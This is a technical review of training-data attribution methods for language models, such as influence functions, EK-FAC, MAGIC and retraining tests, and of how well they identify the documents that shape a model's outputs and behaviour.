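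Grosse and colleagues noticed that documents often looked irrelevant when a few tokens accounted for almost all of their influence. They measure this concentration with the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}}{|a_1|+\dots+|a_n|}$$

where $a_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ to the document's score. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence. If several tokens share it equally, the ratio is 0.71 for two tokens, 0.58 for three and 0.04 for 512. Grosse and colleagues mark a document as spurious if its ratio is above two thirds, and they usually show the highest-ranked document below that threshold. In practice, the filter removes documents in which one or two tokens dominate.

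They don't know whether these documents are errors. Concentrated influence can be real, as in the counting example, where each document affects the query through exactly one token. A sentence naming Agnes Dunmore as the architect of the Tarnwick lighthouse might have nearly all its influence at the word before her name, and the filter would then discard some of the best evidence in the pool. The filter also misses irrelevant documents whose influence is spread over many tokens. Training on a sample of the discarded documents would help show how many of them matter.

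### A test with the property removed

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether top documents have the property that a completion depends on. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a property and find the training sentences that have it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another, with the same initial parameters, on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
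4. Rank a sample of about 5 million training sentences for each of these queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The third step provides evidence, independent of any influence score, that the completion depends on the removed sentences.

Four of the properties were points of English grammar. A model gets a pair of sentences right if it assigns the higher probability to the correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracies are for the largest model, which has 356 million parameters and was trained on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

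| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Words that need a negation or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Question word next to its noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
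| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |

The other tests were about facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and also used a model trained on Wikipedia. To be scored correct, a model had to prefer the right answer to every alternative in three wordings. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia.

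The next table shows how many queries changed from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right, when the sentences were removed. The last column gives the best method's precision, the share of the top ten sentences that had the property. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by influence contrast, the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one.

| Property | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Best precision in top ten |
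|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Words that need a negation | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| Question word next to its noun | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 261 | 158 | 26% |

Even the lowest figure is far above chance. The filter for facts removed about 1% of Wikipedia's sentences across all the facts, so ten random sentences would almost never support a particular fact. But for reflexives and facts, at least 65% of the top ten sentences lacked the property the ranking was supposed to find.

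The rankings may not be the only reason for the low precision. Precision was lowest where many queries also changed from wrong to right, which suggests that some of the selected queries never depended on the removed sentences. For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these changes to competition between answers. Removing sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" to questions about other capitals, so it may now correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Chance differences between the two training runs could have the same effect. If such side effects turned right answers wrong as often as they turned wrong answers right, only about 100 of the 261 Wikipedia facts would have depended on the removed sentences.

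Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter definitions of what a model had learned. Precision was nearly always higher for queries that depended on the removed sentences than for the others. But for reflexives and question words, the method found sentences with the property almost as often when the model's preference didn't depend on them. We would expect this if much of the score came from resemblance.

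The labels were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample for the question-word property, only 62% of the sentences that the filter selected had the property, and the filter found only 62% of the sentences that had it.

### What the other top sentences contained

Most of the grammar sentences without the full property had part of it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also links a boy with a masculine pronoun. For "anymore", some top sentences contained a negation without a word like "anymore", or such a word without a negation. These partial matches could plausibly help the model, but the experiment didn't test this by removing them separately.

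For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences ranked by K-FAC (EK-FAC without the refitted eigenvalues) named only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. A smaller share expressed the same relation between other entities, such as another country and its capital. Sentences that mention only Paris could make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about capitals without teaching the model which country Paris belongs to.

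The precision for facts is somewhat too low because only sentences naming both entities counted as hits. The filter also removed sentences naming just one of the entities, if that entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences. Some apparent misses were therefore among the sentences whose removal made the model forget the fact.

Even when a top sentence has the right grammatical property, it usually also contains the query's key word, so the test doesn't show which of the two raised its score. In the largest model, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found contained the same pronoun as the query. For words that need a negation, 79% of the matching sentences contained the same word as the query.

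BM25 found reflexive sentences with 100% precision, but the test almost guarantees this. The filter defined reflexive sentences by their pronouns, and the pronoun is the only word that differs between the correct and incorrect sentences. BM25 matched the best influence method on question words and did worse on everything else. For facts, the contrast left it with only the two answers to compare, so it scored a sentence about France alone much like one about Paris and France. It did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

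K-FAC had the highest precision for all four grammar properties, but TrackStar was slightly better for facts. Gradient similarity had higher precision than TrackStar for question words (37% versus 15%), although Sindlinger and colleagues describe it as consistently the weakest method. In a smaller test, EK-FAC did almost no better than K-FAC.

All these results come from small models with one random seed and single-sentence documents. Longer documents have more features that could account for a score.

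### When the influence contrast helps

The influence contrast removes whatever a document contributes equally to two sentences. Let $f^+$ be the log-probability of the correct sentence and $f^-$ that of the incorrect one. The influence formula is linear in the query gradient, so subtracting the scores gives

$$\mathcal{I}_{f^+}(z)-\mathcal{I}_{f^-}(z)=-\nabla(f^+-f^-)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

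This is the document's influence on $f^+-f^-$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Sindlinger and colleagues scale gradients to equal length, so the equation holds only approximately for their scores.

Suppose a story about an injured boy adds 0.005 nats to both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A sentence about a king who blamed himself adds 0.003 to the first and takes 0.001 from the second. The story ranks higher for the correct sentence alone, but its contrast is zero, while the sentence about the king has a contrast of 0.004. A document can also have a high contrast only because it makes the wrong sentence less likely, so ranking high by contrast doesn't prove that it supported the right one.

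For "there" sentences, question words and facts, plain rankings were close to the contrast rankings, so the score for the correct sentence was enough. For reflexives and words that need a negation, the contrast gave much higher precision than the score for either sentence alone. This may be because "There are few" makes up most of its test sentence, whereas "himself" is one word in a sentence that is otherwise about a boy getting hurt.

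The contrast requires a known right answer and a wrong one that differs in only one respect. Such a wrong answer is easy to write for a name or a number, but there is no obvious way to write one for a whole paragraph of advice. For the slope questions that Ruis and colleagues used, the wrong answer could keep the wording and change only the results of the calculation, which would remove much of the influence of shared phrases.

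### Measuring influence on a concept

A broad trait such as malice is even harder to capture with pairs of sentences, because a malicious reply can take countless forms. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure a document's influence on a concept inside the model instead of on the completion's log-probability. For each text, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers, its activations. A concept is a direction $v$ in the space of those activations, such as one associated with malicious replies. With positive scores for documents that strengthen the concept, the formula is

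$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla\big(v\cdot a_\ell(x)\big)^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

where $a_\ell(x)$ contains the activations of layer $\ell$ for the query $x$. Only the query gradient is different, so scoring takes about as long as before.

In one example, a model fine-tuned partly on extreme opinions told a user how to take revenge with a weapon. Its reply also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the features that a separate interpretability tool found in them. Groups about legal terms, tax relief and dining ranked high on standard influence scores, while groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime ranked high on concept scores.

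The standard scores may be correct, since a reply's log-probability includes all its tokens, and legal vocabulary in the training documents may well have made many of them more likely. But the scores don't explain why the reply was malicious.

Kowal and colleagues then tested whether removing high-scoring examples could reduce such behaviour. They fine-tuned models on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned again, and had a language model rate the replies for malice and, separately, sycophancy. Filtering by either kind of score reduced the unwanted behaviour, and concept influence worked better than standard influence across the datasets and both traits.

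The advantage was smaller on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning a base model on all of it raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67, but also raised the malice rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned on only the examples that each method rated safest. Concept influence did slightly worse than standard influence on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better once they kept more than 10% of the data.

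The best result came from a simpler method that only measures how strongly each example activates the concept, without using gradients. When trained on the 5% of examples this method rated safest, the model again scored 67 for ability, with a malice rating of 0.8. The method was also about 20 times as fast. However, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples in the mathematics dataset, where wrong sums have little obvious connection with malice.

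Concept influence is useful for finding data that encourage a known trait, but less so for explaining an unexpected reply, because the analyst has to choose the concept first. These experiments also used fine-tuning data, where a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour far more than they would in pretraining.

### Scoring tokens before documents

Yu and colleagues (October 2026) leave the query as it is and change how they combine a document's token scores. The distractors in their tests on made-up functions match the query only in format, so a method that ranks them highly must be responding to something other than the fact.

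Summing all of a document's token scores can hide the evidence. Suppose one token in a 200-token document contributes 1.0 because it states the fact, and the others contribute random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of the random contributions has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the useful token's contribution. If we average only the ten highest token scores, a document with no evidence gets about 0.21 and the useful document about 0.29. These averages vary by chance by only about 0.02, so the two documents are easy to tell apart.

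Selecting tokens didn't help much on its own, except with EK-FAC, because the token that states a learned fact may not be among the top ten under the ordinary loss. Yu and colleagues therefore combined the selection with the negative log-odds. They measured recall, the share of a fact's $N$ supporting documents that appeared in the top $N$. For the six methods they could compare, the combination raised average recall by between 35 (TrackStar) and 72 (gradient similarity) percentage points.

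With ten tokens per document, gradient similarity, EK-FAC and a version of TracIn found nearly all the supporting documents for the made-up functions, even with distractors. Recall fell as the researchers included more tokens. Supporting documents for the made-up sorting rules were harder to find, and the best results required more tokens, probably because a rule depends on several words.

These results complicate the case for the sparsity filter. The useful evidence here was in a few tokens, and Grosse and colleagues treat an extreme form of that pattern as a warning sign. The filter conflicts with these results only when one or two tokens dominate, which might happen in a short statement of a fact.

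Yu and colleagues tested only single-token answers, after fine-tuning on one task. They also knew which documents were correct, so they could see which number of tokens worked best. Someone ranking real pretraining documents would have to guess that number. On an older benchmark with real facts, selecting the top ten tokens changed the results by no more than six percentage points once the negative log-odds were used.

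### How far different methods agree

Two methods that both measure influence accurately should produce similar rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 random training documents for each combination. Four of the methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use embeddings from other models, and three use shared words.

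Methods from different groups mostly disagreed. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings had negligible correlation. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether the difference between two random documents' scores under one method could predict which of them another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same group. Across groups, it exceeded 65% only when a method based on shared words was paired with one based on embeddings.

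The results are hard to interpret even within the gradient group. Gradient similarity and curvature-corrected influence had almost no correlation on average, yet each predicted well which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the whole ranking.

There may be a simpler explanation. Their predictor can do little more than keep the first method's order or reverse it, so if it is right for 75% of pairs, the two rankings must have a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of about +0.5 or −0.5. The average could then be close to zero only if positive and negative correlations cancelled out across queries, models or tasks. In that case, some of the apparent agreement would come from roughly reversed rankings, which put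 harmful documents where the helpful ones should be.

Choices that seem minor can also change a ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues used 16 query pairs for each grammar property to compare query batching, which Grosse and colleagues introduced, with two ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC to compressed gradients. The two compressed versions had rank correlations of at least 0.90 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.75 with query batching. Query batching never had the highest precision in the top ten, but it was always within six percentage points of the best version. The methods could therefore find similar kinds of sentences while ordering the rest differently.

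Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents that each method treated as most similar. In mathematics, the documents often shared a layout, such as a solution divided into steps. Gradient-based and other model-based methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, despite their unrelated topics. BM25 often matched the standard wording of the prompts. Two gradient-based methods may therefore agree on a top document because both respond to the form of its answer. A second gradient-based ranking thus adds little evidence that the document's content mattered.

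## Whether changing the training data changes the model

Researchers can test whether the top-ranked documents changed the model by changing the training data, retraining, and comparing the resulting models. If they keep everything else the same and the models differ by more than chance variation, the change in data caused the difference. Reading the top documents or comparing one ranking with another can't establish this. Retraining still doesn't show which feature of the documents mattered, and the result depends on what else is in the corpus.

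### Designs for a retraining test

The simplest test is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one document. Removing the $k$ highest-ranked documents together should have a larger effect. Researchers compare this effect with that of removing $k$ random documents, since losing any data can change a model. A stricter comparison is to remove the $k$ documents that a keyword search ranks highest.

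These designs test one document or the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score uses all the influence scores:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of the documents each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the completion's log-probability.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the documents in it. The total is the prediction.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

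Suppose a corpus has four documents whose influence scores for one query are 0.05 (A), 0.03 (B), 0 (C) and −0.02 (D). The table compares the predictions with invented measurements for four subsets.

| Documents kept | Predicted total | Measured log-probability | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.08 | −2.10 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.05 | −2.25 | 2 | 3 |
| B, D | 0.01 | −2.20 | 3 | 2 |
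| C, D | −0.02 | −2.40 | 4 | 4 |

If $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks and $n$ is the number of subsets, the score is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times2}{4\times15}=0.8$$

The measured gap between the best and worst subsets is 0.30 nats, three times the predicted gap of 0.10. This error doesn't affect the linear datamodeling score, which compares only the predicted and measured rankings of the subsets.

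Four subsets are too few for a reliable test. *LoRIF* used 100 random halves of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and trained five GPT2-small models from scratch on each half to average out chance variation. Across several versions of an influence method with compressed gradients, the scores ranged from 0.14 with 4 gibibytes of stored gradients to 0.39 with about 2,300. Even the best version predicted the order only loosely. Dropping half the data is a much larger change than the influence formula assumes.

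Training 500 versions of a large language model is infeasible, so Chang and colleagues instead took a single extra training step on each retrieved passage. On GPT2-small, methods with higher linear datamodeling scores also tended to do better on a version of this single-step test, which supports using it to compare gradient-based methods.

### Removing the top-ranked documents

Ruis and colleagues tested the top of the ranking as they had the bottom, but removed the fine-tuning examples with the most positive influence on 50 validation examples. They also ran the test on two reading tasks. The table shows averages over five runs for the largest removals. Higher perplexity and lower accuracy mean the removal harmed the model more.

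| Test | Examples removed | Random | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-2, perplexity | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

DROP is a reading test with free answers, and RACE is a multiple-choice reading test. Both used a 7-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-2.

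The scores correctly predicted that removing these examples would hurt performance. On Wikitext-2, removing the top 50 examples raised perplexity by 0.40 more than removing 50 random ones, nearly half the gap seen when removing 300. The top 50 therefore mattered more per example than the next 250, as the ranking implies. The DROP result shows that removal can also worsen the answers a model writes, although the influence scores estimate only changes in log-probability.

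The evidence from RACE is weaker. The difference of 0.07 is about three or four of the 50 questions and was significant only at the 10% level. EK-FAC's advantage over gradient similarity was also much less consistent on DROP than on Wikitext-2, and gradient similarity did slightly better at 1,000 removed examples.

All of these were fine-tuning runs. Removing a quarter of a fine-tuning set is a drastic change, but 2,500 documents would be less than one in a million of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Ruis and colleagues say that retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on even a subset of its pretraining data would be extremely expensive, so they didn't test whether removing the pages about slopes would make their models worse at calculating slopes.

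*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* provides better evidence about training from scratch, though with very small models. Its experiments cover 15 points of English grammar and use models of about 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The researchers first excluded sentences that directly contained the construction being tested. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained with the same initial parameters and data order.

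For every point of grammar and all five starting models, accuracy on held-out test sentences fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less, so shared words don't explain the result.

Removing the sentences that were influential for one grammar rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on other rules by only 0.3. The largest drops were generally for rules that the original models hadn't learned well, where a small change in a model's preferences can alter many answers.

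This experiment supports the direction of the scores for large groups of sentences, but it doesn't test individual sentences or the predicted size of the effect. The models also trained on the corpus 40 times, unlike most large language models. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained on split corpora too, but they removed sentences with a known property rather than the top-ranked ones.

### Chance variation between training runs

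Single documents are much harder to test than groups of 60,000 sentences. Suppose that removing a document lowers a completion's log-probability by 0.01 nats, and that this log-probability varies across training runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.005 nats would take 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives the general rule that halving the error requires about four times as many runs.

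Much of this variation comes from the random initial parameters and the document order, both of which researchers can keep fixed. But in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of the pretraining of OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models, from the same starting state with the same data in the same order. The results still differed, which the team attributes to how the training program distributes work across GPUs.

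Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the error of a prediction into two parts. If $f$ is the result of one training run and $\hat f$ is the prediction, then on average over runs

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first term on the right. The second term is the variation between runs, which no method can predict from the training data. Fixing the source of randomness removes this term, but the prediction then concerns one particular run instead of the average model.

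*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced SOURCE, reports tests with removals of many sizes. Every method's predictions were much less accurate when only one training example was removed. The scores may be poor for single examples, but random variation would lower the correlation even if the scores were perfect.

Influence scores also vary between runs, as *f-INE* (2025) shows for training on the same data in different orders. It proposes measuring an example's influence by how easily the results of many runs that include it can be told apart from those of many runs that leave it out. This avoids relying on one run, but the score then no longer describes how a particular model came to give its answer.

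### Documents that substitute for one another

A document can also have a small effect because another document contains the same information. Suppose a corpus contains two copies of a page about an obscure fact and no other source for that fact. The probability the model assigns to the right answer might depend on which copies are in the training data, as follows.

| Copies in the training data | Probability of the answer | Change in log-probability |
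|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.90 | none |
| One | 0.88 | −0.022 nats |
| None | 0.02 | −3.81 nats |

Removing either copy alone lowers the log-probability by about 0.022 nats. Adding the two effects gives a predicted drop of 0.045 nats for removing both, but the actual drop is about 85 times as large.

Some documents influence a completion only in combination. If one page explains a code name and another uses it, the model may need both to answer a question. Removing either page then has the same effect as removing both, so adding their separate effects counts that effect twice.

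Substitutes can also hide the effect of removing top documents, since pages further down the ranking may state the same fact. A failed removal test therefore doesn't prove the ranking was wrong. In the grammar study, removing 60,000 random sentences that contained a construction did less damage than removing sentences that gave indirect evidence for it. The researchers point out that for some constructions, most of the direct evidence was still in the corpus and could have taken the place of what they removed.

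*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) addresses this by adding a term for how the effects of documents interact. When choosing a group, the method scores a candidate lower if its effects overlap with those of documents already chosen. An ordinary list of the top 100 lacks this adjustment and may consist largely of near-duplicates.

Adding up scores can still put groups of documents in the right order. Choi and colleagues cite work from 2019 that found high rank correlations between these totals and the effects of retraining, but large errors in the predicted sizes of those effects. This may be good enough for choosing which group to remove, but not for working out how much each rights holder's work contributed.

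### Following the whole training run

EK-FAC uses only the finished model and estimates the proximal Bregman response. SOURCE and MAGIC are trajectory-based, meaning they follow the training run instead. In tests in the paper that introduced SOURCE, it usually predicted the results of training on random subsets of the data better than other methods.

MAGIC calculates the derivative through the whole run exactly, apart from rounding. Let $w_i$ be the weight of document $i$ in training, which is 1 if the document is present and 0 if it is not. For a set $R$ of removed documents, MAGIC predicts

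$$f(\text{without }R)\approx f(\text{all})-\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

where $f$ is the model's loss on the query. To find the derivatives, the program works backwards from the end of training:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters.
2. Load the last training step and calculate how each document in its batch affected the query's loss through that step.
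3. Carry the gradient back through the step to the state before it.
4. Repeat for every earlier step, adding up each document's contributions.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Every run used the same data order and starting parameters but left out a different random 1% of the fine-tuning data. They compared the measured losses on exam questions with the losses predicted by MAGIC, EK-FAC and TRAK. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses, while those of EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. In their examples, MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes accurately, but the other methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

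These results show that the effects of small changes in fine-tuning data can be predictable. EK-FAC therefore failed this test because of its approximations or because it estimates a different quantity, not because training is chaotic. But the test removed random examples rather than the top-ranked ones, which may interact more strongly. MAGIC's predictions also became less accurate when the researchers removed up to 20% of the data, because its formula extrapolates linearly.

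The main obstacle is that each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Explaining a single completion from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model would occupy its training cluster for about five to eight months. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes work on recovering the derivatives for many queries at once. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard training setups need modification to do this.

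A 2026 audit found that cheaper trajectory-based methods can have large errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed one example from one training step, left all other steps unchanged, and measured the change in loss at the end of training. They compared this with SGD-influence, an older method that estimates the change as

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_s)$$

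Here $s$ is the step that used the document $z$, $T$ is the end of training, $\ell$ is the loss on the query, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ is the curvature at step $t$. The product describes how each later step changes the original parameter shift.

The formula assumes plain gradient steps, but most language models are trained with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale later steps, so removing a document also changes those averages. Deng and colleagues derived a version that accounts for this. The table shows the rank correlation of both versions with the measured changes.

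| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain steps | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but large errors remained at higher learning rates. In image classifiers, Deng and colleagues found that errors also grew with the number of steps between an image's use and the end of training. Estimates were nearly perfect within a batch when very few steps remained. Pretraining is long and often uses higher learning rates than fine-tuning, so these methods may be least reliable for documents that a model saw early in pretraining. The audit covered models of up to 1 billion parameters and did not test MAGIC.

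### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Many practical uses of influence scores concern a model's broad behaviour rather than its loss on one completion, and the evidence for these uses is less encouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in the inverse curvature matrix, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the definition of influence itself, because changing the parameters doesn't always change the model's behaviour.

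In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of changing the same fine-tuning examples to affect how often a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to find the examples that should most strengthen or weaken this behaviour. One example expected to strengthen it asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its answer explained that she is fictional.

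Deleting 2.5% of the fine-tuning data at a time, or doubling its weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of these changes, so they failed this test.

Rewriting the answers worked much better. The models declined unanswerable questions more often when the researchers replaced the answers with refusals, and less often when the replacements were attempts to answer. Rewriting random examples had substantially smaller effects.

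A similar experiment measured the difference for refusing harmful requests. The table gives the results for OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters on HarmBench, a safety test where a higher score is better. The unchanged model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Top of the ranking | Bottom of the ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
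| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the top examples lowered the score and doubling the weight of the bottom examples raised it, when each should have done the opposite. Rewriting the top examples so that they complied with requests cut the score in half. Rewriting them to refuse had the side effect of making the model refuse many more harmless requests on another test.

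Rewriting an example may have a larger effect than deleting it, because deletion leaves similar examples in the data that teach the same behaviour, whereas the rewritten example teaches the opposite. Rewriting also changes the example's gradient, so its original influence score doesn't predict the result. When Luo and colleagues rewrote examples to encourage declining and recalculated their scores, the originally negative scores became positive. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though it didn't predict the effect of deleting them.

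This seems to conflict with the removal tests by Ruis and colleagues, but the experiments differ. On DROP and RACE, Ruis's team removed up to a quarter of the data and measured the effect on the same questions they had used to choose the examples. Luo and colleagues changed far less data and tested a general behaviour on new questions.

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that removing fine-tuning examples associated with a behaviour often had very little effect on OLMo models. They tried many standard attribution methods on behaviours such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. Some of these behaviours may already have been present before fine-tuning, and the researchers re-ran some key experiments starting from a model that had only been pretrained.

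In a comment on Rosser and Lee's article, a reader describes a quick replication suggesting that removing bold text from the right examples does help. The reader also found much more bold text in the base model's replies than the article had reported, possibly because the reader used different questions. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the bold-text result is weak evidence against attribution methods in general.

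### Replacing documents during pretraining

Nadkarni and colleagues tested how documents affect factual knowledge by changing short segments of OLMo 2's pretraining. They took facts that the model had just learned, such as which country a town is in, and found the documents in the preceding segment that contained both names. They replaced these documents with unrelated ones, reran the segment, and tested the facts again.

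Accuracy fell but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, the model no longer learned the facts, while its accuracy on other facts hardly changed. This required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents.

Many top-ranked documents name only one of a fact's two entities, and this result makes it more plausible that such documents can matter. It doesn't validate the rankings, because Nadkarni and colleagues chose documents by the entities they name rather than by their influence. The model could also have learned part of each fact from earlier segments.

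For exam questions, the researchers chose up to 1,000 documents per question with BM25 or a search based on text embeddings. On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing these documents reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on newly learned answers from 80.6% to 50.6% with BM25 and to 55.0% with embeddings. When they instead moved relevant documents into an earlier segment, accuracy on questions that the model would normally have learned later rose from 11.9% to 59.4% with BM25.

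These are real pretraining runs, so they avoid the main limitation of the fine-tuning tests, but they cover only 150 to 500 training steps near the start. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that influence functions could be used to choose which documents to replace. Replacing the same number of documents chosen by each method would show whether those chosen by influence matter more for learning a fact than those chosen by BM25.
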